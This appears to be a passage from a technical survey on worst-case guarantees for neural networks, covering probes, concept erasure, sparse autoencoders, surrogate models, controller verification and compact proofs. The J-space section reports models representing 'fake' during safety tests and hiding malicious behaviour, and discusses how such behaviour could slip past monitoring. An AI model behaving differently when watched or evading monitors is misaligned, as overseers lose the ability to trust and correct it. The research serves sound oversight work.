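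| Compute pairwise ANDs (k fixed) | Between √(m log m) and √m × log m | Multiplies the number by at least 1.4 |

Trained networks may be well below these limits. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy model of the AND problem, notes that its model does not come close to them because it has more parameters than it needs.

Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes. If so, a complete list of features could be almost as long as the list of parameters, and inspecting it would save little work. They cite researchers who extracted about twelve million readable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of the full set. The saving has to come from sparsity, which means that only a few features matter on any one input.

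### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to reduce activations to something readable. It computes a single number, b·x + c, from the activations x, and classifies a concept as present if that number is positive. To train a probe, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept and fits the weights b and the constant c to separate the two groups.

A trained probe is an ordinary classifier, so testing it on fresh data can bound its error rate. But a low error rate does not show that the network uses the information the probe has found.

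The direction used to detect a feature can also differ from the direction that represents it, so a probe that detects a feature perfectly can be a poor tool for controlling it. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8). A probe for "cat" that doesn't respond to "happy" needs weights perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). The weights (1, −0.75) work, since they give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The matching probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25). Adding the cat probe's weights to the activations to strengthen "cat" also lowers the "happy" reading by 0.94.

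### Erasing a concept

A developer may also want to remove a concept, so that the network cannot base decisions on, say, a person's gender. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) gave a method for this, with a proof, in *LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form*. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure.

For a concept with two groups, the method makes the average activation the same in both. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction along which the two averages differ, and then undoes the rescaling:

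r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W does the rescaling, and P picks out the direction to remove. Of all linear edits of this kind that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

No linear probe trained on the edited activations can achieve a lower expected loss than is possible by always giving the same answer. This theorem holds for every convex loss, including those usually used to train probes. A loss is convex if the loss of an average of several answers is never more than the average of their losses. A linear probe's average loss over one group is therefore at least the loss of the answer it gives at that group's average activation. After the edit, both groups have the same average activation, so the probe cannot do better than always giving its answer at that average.

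LEACE's guarantee does not extend to non-linear classifiers. Suppose that along some direction, one group's activations are +1 half the time and −1 the other half, while the other group's are always 0. Both groups average zero, so LEACE leaves this direction unchanged, but squaring the activation separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a network are non-linear, so the network could still use the concept.

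Even for linear classifiers, the theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not convex. For example, one group might have an activation of +1 90% of the time and −9 otherwise, while the other has −1 90% of the time and +9 otherwise. Both averages are zero, yet the linear rule "above zero" classifies 90% of cases correctly. Ordinary probe training would miss this rule because errors on the rare large values add so much to the loss, but someone who searched for accuracy directly could find it. The averages may also be equal on one distribution of text but differ on another, where a linear probe could then recover the concept.

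### Sparse autoencoders

Both probes and LEACE require labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a second network with a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activations it describes:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts all the tables and constants to minimise the average of

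‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. After training, a person or another language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

Minimizing this loss leaves some error by design. If x consists of one feature at strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 unexplained. A feature with a true strength below 0.1 is left out of the description. Many newer versions avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of f, but they still discard the rest.

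### Do the features belong to the network?

If the features are real parts of the network, training a second autoencoder should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 features each, autoencoders trained on one part of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, since a broad feature such as "scientist" may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others as the dictionary grows.

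Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this instability is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that every activation combines at most K features from a true list, and prove that if the activations cover enough combinations, any shorter list that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one activation. They illustrate this with a person who has always seen a tree beside a sidewalk and coins one word for the pair. This saves a word until the person sees a tree alone and has to say "tree-and-sidewalk, no sidewalk".

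From this they derive that a small autoencoder with the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible loss should approximately recover the most common features in its training data, and that larger autoencoders should add rarer ones. They tested this prediction with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature autoencoders had a match in every larger one. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for directions from principal component analysis. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones, as the theory predicts.

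Both findings can be true, since the common features may be stable while the many rare ones in a large dictionary vary from run to run. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, so the result may not carry over to the inner layers of a chatbot. Recovering the most frequent features first is a poor fit for safety, because a feature that becomes active only when a user types a secret trigger would be among the last to appear. If two features always occur together in the training data, no autoencoder can separate them.

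Readable features are also weaker evidence of what a network has learned than they seem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose parameters were random. Automated interpretability scores were similar for features from random and trained models. Some of the structure in text survives a random calculation, so a feature that responds to legal documents may reflect the documents rather than anything the network has learned.

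Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came close on other standard tests. In a synthetic problem where the true features were known, trained autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

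Simple methods have usually matched or beaten sparse autoencoders at practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than a hundred datasets, including ones with little data, wrong labels or a distribution shift. The autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that the difference between two groups' average activations detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and that a written instruction steered a model better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse-autoencoder probes, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

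An autoencoder is a reasonable tool for exploration because it can turn up concepts that nobody expected, whereas a probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. This isn't enough for a guarantee, because the autoencoder's list of features may be incomplete, and failing to find a dangerous feature in it doesn't rule one out.

### Bounding what was discarded

To turn a reduced description into a guarantee, somebody has to limit what the discarded part can do. Write the activations as x = x̂ + r, where x̂ is the description and r is the residual. The rest of the network, g, turns activations into an output. Suppose that changing the activations by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. L is then a Lipschitz constant for g, and

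‖g(x) − g(x̂)‖ ≤ L × ‖r‖

With a constant of 50 and a residual of 0.1, the output can change by up to 5. Suppose the output is the log-odds that a chatbot refuses a request. If the reduced description gives a refusal probability of 99%, the log-odds are 4.6. Subtracting 5 leaves −0.4, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 40%. Checking the reduced description would then establish very little about the real model.

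The simplest way to get L is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. If each of 20 layers can double it, L is about a million, even if no actual change grows by that much. Some standard components have no finite limit on how much they can stretch a change unless their inputs are bounded. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves this for the usual form of attention. A worst-case guarantee also needs a limit on the residual for every input it covers, because an average residual measured on a sample supports only a claim about averages.

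Most papers on dimensionality reduction report the share of variance explained, which is a poor substitute for this bound. Variance is an average of squared lengths, so if activations have a typical length of 1 and a description explains 99% of their variance, the residual has a typical length of √0.01, or 0.1. The residual in the example above has the same length, so 99% of variance explained can be compatible with a completely different output, even before considering unusual inputs.

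Rare inputs make the problem worse. Suppose a direction is inactive on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000, but on the remaining one is as strong as everything else combined. A description that omits this direction can still explain about 99.99% of the total variance, but it misses the strongest part of the network's activity on that one input.

### A small part with a large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives evidence from Anthropic's production Claude models that variance and influence can be very different. The paper uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes in each layer's activations affect the model's final layer, at the current token and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. For each layer, this gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along that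 direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the token at some point.

Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. In the middle layers, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance.

They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before the model answered, they replaced either the J-space part of the item's internal representation or the rest of it with the matching part of another item's representation, at the same strength. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

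The J-space also affects reasoning that the model does not write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions of this type, replacing the J-space part of the unspoken concept's representation produced the new concept's answer 61% of the time, while replacing the rest of the representation did so 28% of the time. When Gurnee and colleagues prevented the rest from affecting the J-space, the success rate from replacing it fell to 6%.

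The remaining 90% or more of the variance still matters for other tasks. When the researchers swapped the J-space's "Spanish" for "French", the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero at the heaviest setting, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Which part of an activation is safe to ignore therefore depends on which outputs have to stay the same.

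This makes the J-space useful for monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" there when a model was in a safety test, and removing these representations sometimes brought out hidden malicious behaviour. However, they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. A harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space, and a plan whose central concept has no single-token name might not show up clearly.

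### When a simplified model stops matching

Even if a direct check shows that a simplified network behaves like the original, the two may differ on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small language models on artificial tasks, such as completing strings of balanced brackets, and also studied code completion. They then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping only a few principal directions or by replacing similar vectors with a shared one, and ran the simplified versions.

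On inputs like those in training, the simplified versions closely matched the original networks. The match was worse on inputs that required applying the rules in new circumstances, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly. In other cases it did better than the original, which is more dangerous for a safety check because an inspector would conclude that the network had learned a general rule when it had not.

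A reduced description's agreement with the network on the training distribution does not bound its error on other inputs. Discarded directions that barely affect the network's output on familiar inputs may affect it greatly on unfamiliar ones.

### Borrowing renormalisation from physics

Physicists use a family of methods called renormalisation to decide which details of a system can be ignored. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose adapting these methods to neural networks to obtain a bound on the discarded detail, which current tools don't provide.

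A textbook example of such a method starts with a long row of tiny magnets that point up (+1) or down (−1). Each magnet directly influences only its neighbours, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.9. Removing every second magnet leaves a row of the same kind, with a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, between the new neighbours. After five rounds, neighbouring magnets are ones that were originally 32 places apart, and their correlation is 0.9³², or about 0.034. Turning one of them from down to up therefore changes the expected value of the other by only about 0.07, which is a proved limit on how much a distant detail matters. On a two-dimensional grid, however, the same procedure creates direct links between magnets that are far apart, so a description using only links between neighbours no longer works.

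For a neural network, the method would start from a set of features, an ordering of them from coarse to fine, a cutoff, and an observable with an error budget ε. The observable is whatever has to stay the same, such as a model's tendency to deceive. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observable, and a bound on the effect of the features it discards. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that, given the coarse description, no change confined to the discarded directions can move the observable by more than ε. This bound could be much tighter than a general Lipschitz bound, because the Lipschitz constant L would need to cover only the discarded directions and one observable. They think a probabilistic version is more achievable at first.

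This is still a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues propose a toy model, in which coarse and fine features are known in advance, and a general method for real networks, but they have yet to develop either. Their main conjecture is that training organises a network's features along some natural scale, as distance organises the magnets. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, offer the clearest analogy because they form broad shapes before fine textures. For language models, Greenspan and colleagues point to suggestive patterns, such as a few strong directions followed by many weak ones, but nobody has identified the right scale. They expect rigorous results in toy models first and accept that the guarantees may weaken in realistic settings.

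Their aim also differs from that of much other physics-inspired work. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging theory that favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. Such a theory might show which quantities matter, but it would not by itself rule out a rare harmful output.

Physicists call a variable dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks at every round of simplification yet still has a decisive effect on the large-scale result. Greenspan and colleagues list such variables among the ways their approach could fail. Low-variance directions are one of their candidates for safe removal, and the J-space experiments show how risky removing them could be. Greenspan and colleagues propose disturbing the discarded directions and checking that the observable barely changes. This test could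 expose a dangerous variable, but without a proof, it covers only the disturbances that someone has tried.

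## Replacing the network with a simpler model of known error

It is hard to bound the effect of the discarded part of a network's activity, partly because later layers may magnify a small error. Another approach is to check a property on a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that stands in for the whole network. We can then measure how often the surrogate's outputs differ from the network's by running both on the same inputs.

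### A proof for the surrogate, a sample for the network

First, somebody proves that the surrogate g has the property. Then they bound how often the network f disagrees with g. The network can violate the property only on inputs where g violates it or the two disagree, so

P[ f violates ] ≤ P[ g violates ] + P[ f and g disagree ]

Suppose the surrogate for a message filter is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes/no questions about a message and ends in a label. An engineer checks every branch and proves that the tree never labels a message harmless if it names an explosive, so the first term is zero. The engineer then runs the tree and the network on 30,000 fresh random messages and finds no disagreement. By the 3/n rule, the second term is at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The same bound therefore applies to how often the network wrongly passes a message that names an explosive.

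This limit holds only for the distribution that supplied the messages, and simplified models that match a network on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. The limit also allows high failure rates on rare topics. If one message in 1,000 names an explosive, the sample contains only about 30 of them, and the network could pass 10% of such messages without exceeding the limit. To establish a limit of 1 in 10,000 for these messages alone, the engineer would need 30,000 of them.

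The engineer could have skipped the tree, because checking the network's own labels on the same 30,000 messages and finding no violation would give the same limit. The surrogate helps mainly when there are many properties to check. A single sample measuring agreement between the tree and the network supports every property of the tree that anyone proves later, whereas direct testing needs a slightly wider margin for each property added. The surrogate would help far more if the second step were also a proof, since a guarantee that f and g agree on every input would mean the property holds for the network without exception.

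### Extracting a decision tree from a network

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studied when a faithful surrogate can be found at all. Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it. The paper defines "PAC-distillation" by analogy with PAC learning. Given a network f from a source class and n random inputs from an unknown distribution, the procedure must return a model g from a target class such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

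P[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε

A learning procedure gets only the correct labels of the n inputs. A distillation procedure gets the network itself, including its parameters.

This greatly reduces the need for data. Learning from a finite class takes about ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples. If the target class can match every source model arbitrarily closely, distillation needs only ln(1/δ)/ε, up to a constant factor, however large the two classes are, provided both are countable. The same formula gives the number of agreeing inputs needed to check a single surrogate chosen in advance, which is 30,000 for the message filter. The advantage can disappear when the target class contains no good match and the aim is to find the best model available, and for some classes no finite number of samples is enough.

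The sample bound doesn't cover computing time, which is the harder problem. Boix-Adserà begins with networks whose answer depends on only k of the d bits in their input. Learning such a function from noisy examples is widely believed to take at least on the order of d^k steps, or 10^30 for k = 10 and d = 1,000. Running the network on chosen inputs is much quicker. The search starts with two random inputs that give different answers. Switching half of the differing bits in one of them produces a third input, whose answer must differ from that of at least one of the first two. The search continues with that pair, and after about ten rounds the remaining pair differs in only one bit, which must affect the answer. Finding all ten relevant bits this way, with a 5% chance of failure, takes on the order of a few thousand runs.

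The resulting table has 1,024 rows and agrees with the network on every possible input. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it assumes that only ten bits matter. If the network's output also depended on one rare pattern of 50 bits, the random runs would almost certainly miss it.

Decision trees are more difficult. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general, and being able to run the network doesn't remove the difficulty. Boix-Adserà's solution also uses the activations. Every path down from the top of a tree is an AND of conditions, such as "x₃ is true and x₇ is false". The theorem assumes that the network represents each of these ANDs linearly. For every path S, finished or not, there must be weights w_S, of limited size, with

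w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x

where φ(x) is the list of activations. A linear probe can test whether a given AND meets this condition. Because the unfinished paths must meet it too, a search can start with single conditions and extend only those that pass. With 100 inputs there are 200 single conditions, compared with about 1.3 million ANDs of three.

Under this assumption, the time needed grows only as a power of the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the size of the tree. For arbitrary input distributions, it also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth, and at a depth of 30 that factor exceeds a billion. Boix-Adserà also reports extracting trees from real networks trained to reproduce decision trees.

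The theorem requires exact linear readings, but features in superposition interfere with one another. A bigger limitation is that few networks of practical interest compute anything like a small tree. Boix-Adserà accepts this and hopes linear representations will also help extract richer kinds of model. Even a successful extraction from arbitrary data guarantees only that the extracted model agrees with the network on average over the input distribution.

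### The largest gap between two models

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, deliberately avoided averages, on the grounds that harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody anticipated. They defined a model's maximum deviation as

max over x in C of gap( f(x), f₀(x) )

The reference model f₀ is one that people already regard as safe, such as a credit score used for decades or a regulator-approved version of a medical device. The certification set C contains every input the model might receive, however improbable. The gap can be the difference between two predicted probabilities.

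For some models, a computer can find this maximum exactly. Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a box, with a range of allowed values for every feature, and gives one output throughout it. Where a box from one tree overlaps a box from another, the difference between the two outputs is constant, so it only needs to be computed once. If one tree has 50 leaves and the other has 8, at most 400 comparisons cover every input, even if the features are continuous.

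An additive model calculates a separate score for each feature and adds the scores, sometimes converting the total to a probability. If the features can vary independently, the largest possible total is the sum of the largest scores. For 20 features with 32 possible scores each, finding it takes 640 evaluations instead of 32^20, or about 10^30. When the reference model is a decision tree, the calculation finds the largest and smallest totals within each leaf. Random forests, which average many trees, are harder because the search must find combinations of overlapping leaves across all the trees. Wei and colleagues used a method that can be stopped at any time and still gives upper and lower limits on the maximum.

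In one case study, Wei and colleagues used an eight-leaf decision tree as the reference for US mortgage applications and compared it with a more accurate additive model that predicted the probability of approval. The additive model's predictions exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments took up more than 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance, but the additive model gave them a higher one because they had asked for preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's prediction. The additive model's predictions fell furthest below the tree's for applicants with low incomes who wanted to borrow the full value of the property or more. The tree put them in a mixed group with a 65% chance of approval, and the additive model's lower figure was arguably better. A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate, and Wei and colleagues warn against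 treating it as a score to minimise.

In census data on incomes, the search led to an additive model's score that dropped for no apparent reason within a narrow range of reported capital losses, roughly $1,600 to $1,760. For both additive models and logistic regression, the maximum was larger over the surroundings of the test cases than over the test cases themselves, so testing alone would have understated it.

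None of these methods works for a neural network, but a readable surrogate g could provide a link:

max gap(f, f₀) ≤ max gap(f, g) + max gap(g, f₀)

If g is a tree or an additive model, the last term can be computed, but the middle term is hard to bound. Among methods for explaining a trained model, Wei and colleagues know of none that bounds it over every input, and finding that bound may be as hard as the original problem. Existing neural network verifiers mostly compare a single network's output with a constant, in a small neighbourhood of a given input.

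A random sample can bound the difference between the network and g, but only with an average-case claim. Suppose a proof shows that g is within 0.20 of the reference on every application in C, and the network is within 0.05 of g on 30,000 applications drawn at random. Then, with 95% confidence, the network is within 0.25 of the reference on all but at most 1 in 10,000 applications. This result doesn't cover every application in C, even though the proof about g does.

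### Verifying a controller through generated images

Certification sets with simple shapes also contain inputs that cannot occur, so the computed worst case can be worse than the real one. This problem is severe for images, because almost every combination of pixel values is noise that no camera would produce. A second use of surrogates is to replace the camera instead of the network.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on the wing. Each input image has 128 pixels, but two numbers describe the aircraft's situation: its distance from the centre line and its heading error. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.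 The generator takes those two numbers plus two more for variation between images taken in the same position. Connecting its output to the steering network's input gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128.

A verifier can now cover every case by dividing the possible positions and headings into a grid, here 128 by 128 cells, and calculating a range of steering commands for each cell. To do this, it passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. If a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. The final range includes every command the controller could give in that cell, and perhaps some that it could not. The verifier then calculates where the aircraft could be one step later and repeats the process. If all the calculated positions are on the runway, every start in the cell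 is safe. If some are off it, the result may be inconclusive, because the ranges may be too wide.

Even this small problem needed simplifying. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, explain that the earlier work reduced the original images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale. A smaller network trained to imitate the image generator then replaced it, so the proof applied to an approximation of the generator, which was itself an approximation of the camera.

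Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder test, in which a network has to stop a car in front of an obstacle. The network receives a 32 by 32 image 20 times a second, estimates the distance and sets the brakes. To keep the ranges from widening at every step, they analysed several steps together as one large network. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) continued this work in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They first simulated runs from many starting points in each cell to look for crashes. For the remaining cells, they combined forward ranges with a backward calculation of the states from which a crash is still possible. The backward calculation settled more than half of the cells that they proved safe in the greyscale version.

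The table gives the results for 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of starting distances and speeds.

| Image generator | Verification by | Processor time (GPU-hours) | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

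The number of crashes is a poor measure of the controller's performance. At the benchmark's maximum deceleration of 7.9 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, and no controller could avoid a crash from about 32% of the starting conditions.

The world model in the last row, by Akinwande and colleagues, is a small network trained to draw the scene from the car's distance and speed plus a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every combination within those ranges. The extra inputs of a GAN have no clear meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof over a range of them covers. A simpler world model, which Geng and colleagues published in 2025, is easier to verify but draws only one image for each state, so it leaves out all variation in conditions.

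All of these proofs cover only the images that the generator can make. If a stain on the lens or an unusual reflection is outside the generator's range, the proofs guarantee nothing about how the controller will respond to it. The generators also reproduce images imperfectly. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the greyscale GAN scored 0.449 on images it had not been trained on, and the colour world model scored 0.823. The only benchmark with no unresolved cells therefore uses the less faithful generator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their generator's images to a camera's, and they trained and tested it entirely on simulated images.

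They also had to change the controller. The colour results are for a version whose distance estimates are off by 0.38 metres on average. The version released with the benchmark is off by only 0.17 metres, but it uses attention, for which verifiers still calculate loose ranges. In ten GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe for the less accurate version and 10 for the released one.

Sampling could again connect the proof to the real system. Suppose somebody records 30,000 random frames from real drives, and in every frame the controller's braking command falls within the range calculated from generated images. Then, with about 95% confidence, exceptions occur in at most 1 in 10,000 frames. The benchmark follows the car for 238 frames, and a single exception could invalidate the proof for that drive, so the chance of an exception during a drive is at most 238 in 10,000, or about 2.4%. In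 2023, Geng and colleagues took a similar statistical approach. They verified low-dimensional stand-ins for image-based controllers and added an error term for the difference between the stand-in and the original, so their result holds with high confidence but is not a strict proof.

A crash found with a generator needs less support, because someone can try to reproduce it with a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models carry over to real systems.

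### Training a network that starts out readable

If training produced a readable model directly, there would be no gap between surrogate and network to bound. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) gives such a training method for functions with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. The method builds a logical formula from AND, OR and XOR (true when an odd number of inputs are true), then translates it exactly into a neural network.

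The formula grows in stages:

1. For each input bit, the program looks at pairs of training examples that differ only in that bit, and counts how often switching the bit changes whether the current formula is wrong.
2. It picks the K bits with the most influence and makes a table with one row for each combination of their values. Each row records whether the formula is usually wrong there.
3. Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, turns the table into a short formula.
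4. The program combines this correction with the existing formula by XOR, which reverses the answer wherever the correction is true.

The translation uses small groups of units. Let s be the number of true inputs out of r. Then max(0, s − r + 1) − max(0, s − r) equals 1 when all r are true and 0 otherwise, which is an AND. For two inputs, max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) gives 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2, which is an XOR. The network agrees with the formula on every combination of bits, though further ordinary training may break this match.

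An exact match with a formula doesn't mean that the formula is right about unseen inputs. For that, Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove a separate statistical bound. With B input bits, T training examples and m stages,

error ≤ c × √( m (2^S + S ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T )

where c is an unspecified constant and S is the largest number of bits on which the remaining errors depend at any stage. The proof assumes that the influence estimates are accurate enough to pick the right bits and that each stage uses fresh data. The actual program reuses its data.

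The bound is loose at the sizes tested. In one experiment, the answer depended on 8 of 15 bits, and the program had 1,000 examples. Even with c set to 1 and only one stage, the bound on the error at δ = 5% is 52%, which is no better than guessing, while the measured error was 0.7%.

The targets were random functions of a few bits. The table compares the readable networks with networks of the same depth and width trained in the usual way.

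| Input bits | Bits that matter | Bits per stage (K) | Training examples | Readable network | Usual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 76.3% | 99.8% |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 93.2% |

The method works best when a single stage can include every bit that matters. Standard training was more accurate in seven of the eleven setups that Ghoukasian and Kratsios tried, including two where the program had the complete table of answers. With 23 bits and 4,000 examples, few pairs of examples differ in exactly one bit, so the influence estimates are poor.

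A formula with up to 20 corrections may also be hard for a person to follow, because each correction can reverse the answers of those before it, though a program could still check the formula. Input size is a more serious limit, since the largest experiment had 23 input bits, whereas the reduced 128-pixel image from the taxiing problem takes 1,024 bits at the usual 8 bits per pixel.

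## Proving performance from a network's mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can sometimes work out from a trained network's parameters how it computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks, with far less computation than running the networks on every possible input would take.

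### What counts as a proof

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's parameters and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once, that this number is never too high:

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every network M of the given design

Running C on a particular network then proves that the network's accuracy is at least the number C returns. People use the explanation to decide which calculations C can skip. If the explanation is wrong, the proof still holds, but the number is low.

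The program C computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Because the argument that this bound is valid is short, Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. A program that always returns zero gives a valid bound without any arithmetic, but the bound is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most arithmetic. The explanation of the network's mechanism is meant to make a program between these extremes possible.

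Accuracy here is the average over all inputs, each weighted equally. The limit is calculated without sampling, so unlike a test result, it can't be wrong because of an unrepresentative sample.

### How the network finds the largest number

The task is to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. With K = 4, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on this task from different random starting values, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

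Each network is a very small transformer, the design behind most language models. It has a single attention head and only 8,320 parameters. The head gives each number in the input an attention score a, which also depends on the last number. It then turns the scores into weights w that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^a. The network's score for a candidate answer t is

w₁ × copy(x₁, t) + … + w₄ × copy(x₄, t) + direct(x₄, t)

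Here "copy" is a table of how strongly each number counts towards each answer, and "direct" is a smaller contribution from the last number alone. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

Gross and colleagues examined one network closely and then checked their findings on all 151 networks. They found that the network gives most of the weight to the largest number and copies it. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in a number's size, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the one just below it. In the copy table, all but the smallest numbers raise their own output score the most. The direct contribution and the order of the numbers have little effect.

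This explanation is enough to prove the network right on some inputs but not others. In the network studied most closely, full attention to the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. A smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points before its lower attention weight is taken into account. That weight reduces the effect to about 12.5 points for a number one step below the largest, which could still outweigh the 7, and to 0.3 points for a number four steps below. A proof can therefore largely leave out numbers far below the largest, but close ones require a detailed analysis of the copy table.

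### Replacing many cases with the worst one

The first shortcut comes from the way attention combines numbers. Fix the largest number m, the last number and a wrong answer t. Multiplying out the weights shows that m beats t exactly when a sum with one term for each number in the input is negative:

T(x₁) + T(x₂) + T(x₃) + T(x₄) < 0

Each term is e^a times the amount by which that number, together with the direct contribution, favours t over m. For the input (5, 17, 40, 12), the terms for 5 and 17 add up to at most twice the larger term. So if the network is right about both (5, 5, 40, 12) and (17, 17, 40, 12), it must be right about the original input.

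So C only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It assumes the worst possible order for each, which leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million. The proved accuracy averages 95.3%. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. C can group all numbers at least g steps below the largest and assume that each is as harmful as the worst of them. This leaves about 6,300 cases. C then counts an input as a failure if it contains a smaller number within g steps of the largest, even if the network gets it right. In one network, this rule alone counted about 6.9% of inputs as failures. The search for suitable values of g does not count towards the length of the proof, although the simplest search takes longer than running the network on every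 input.

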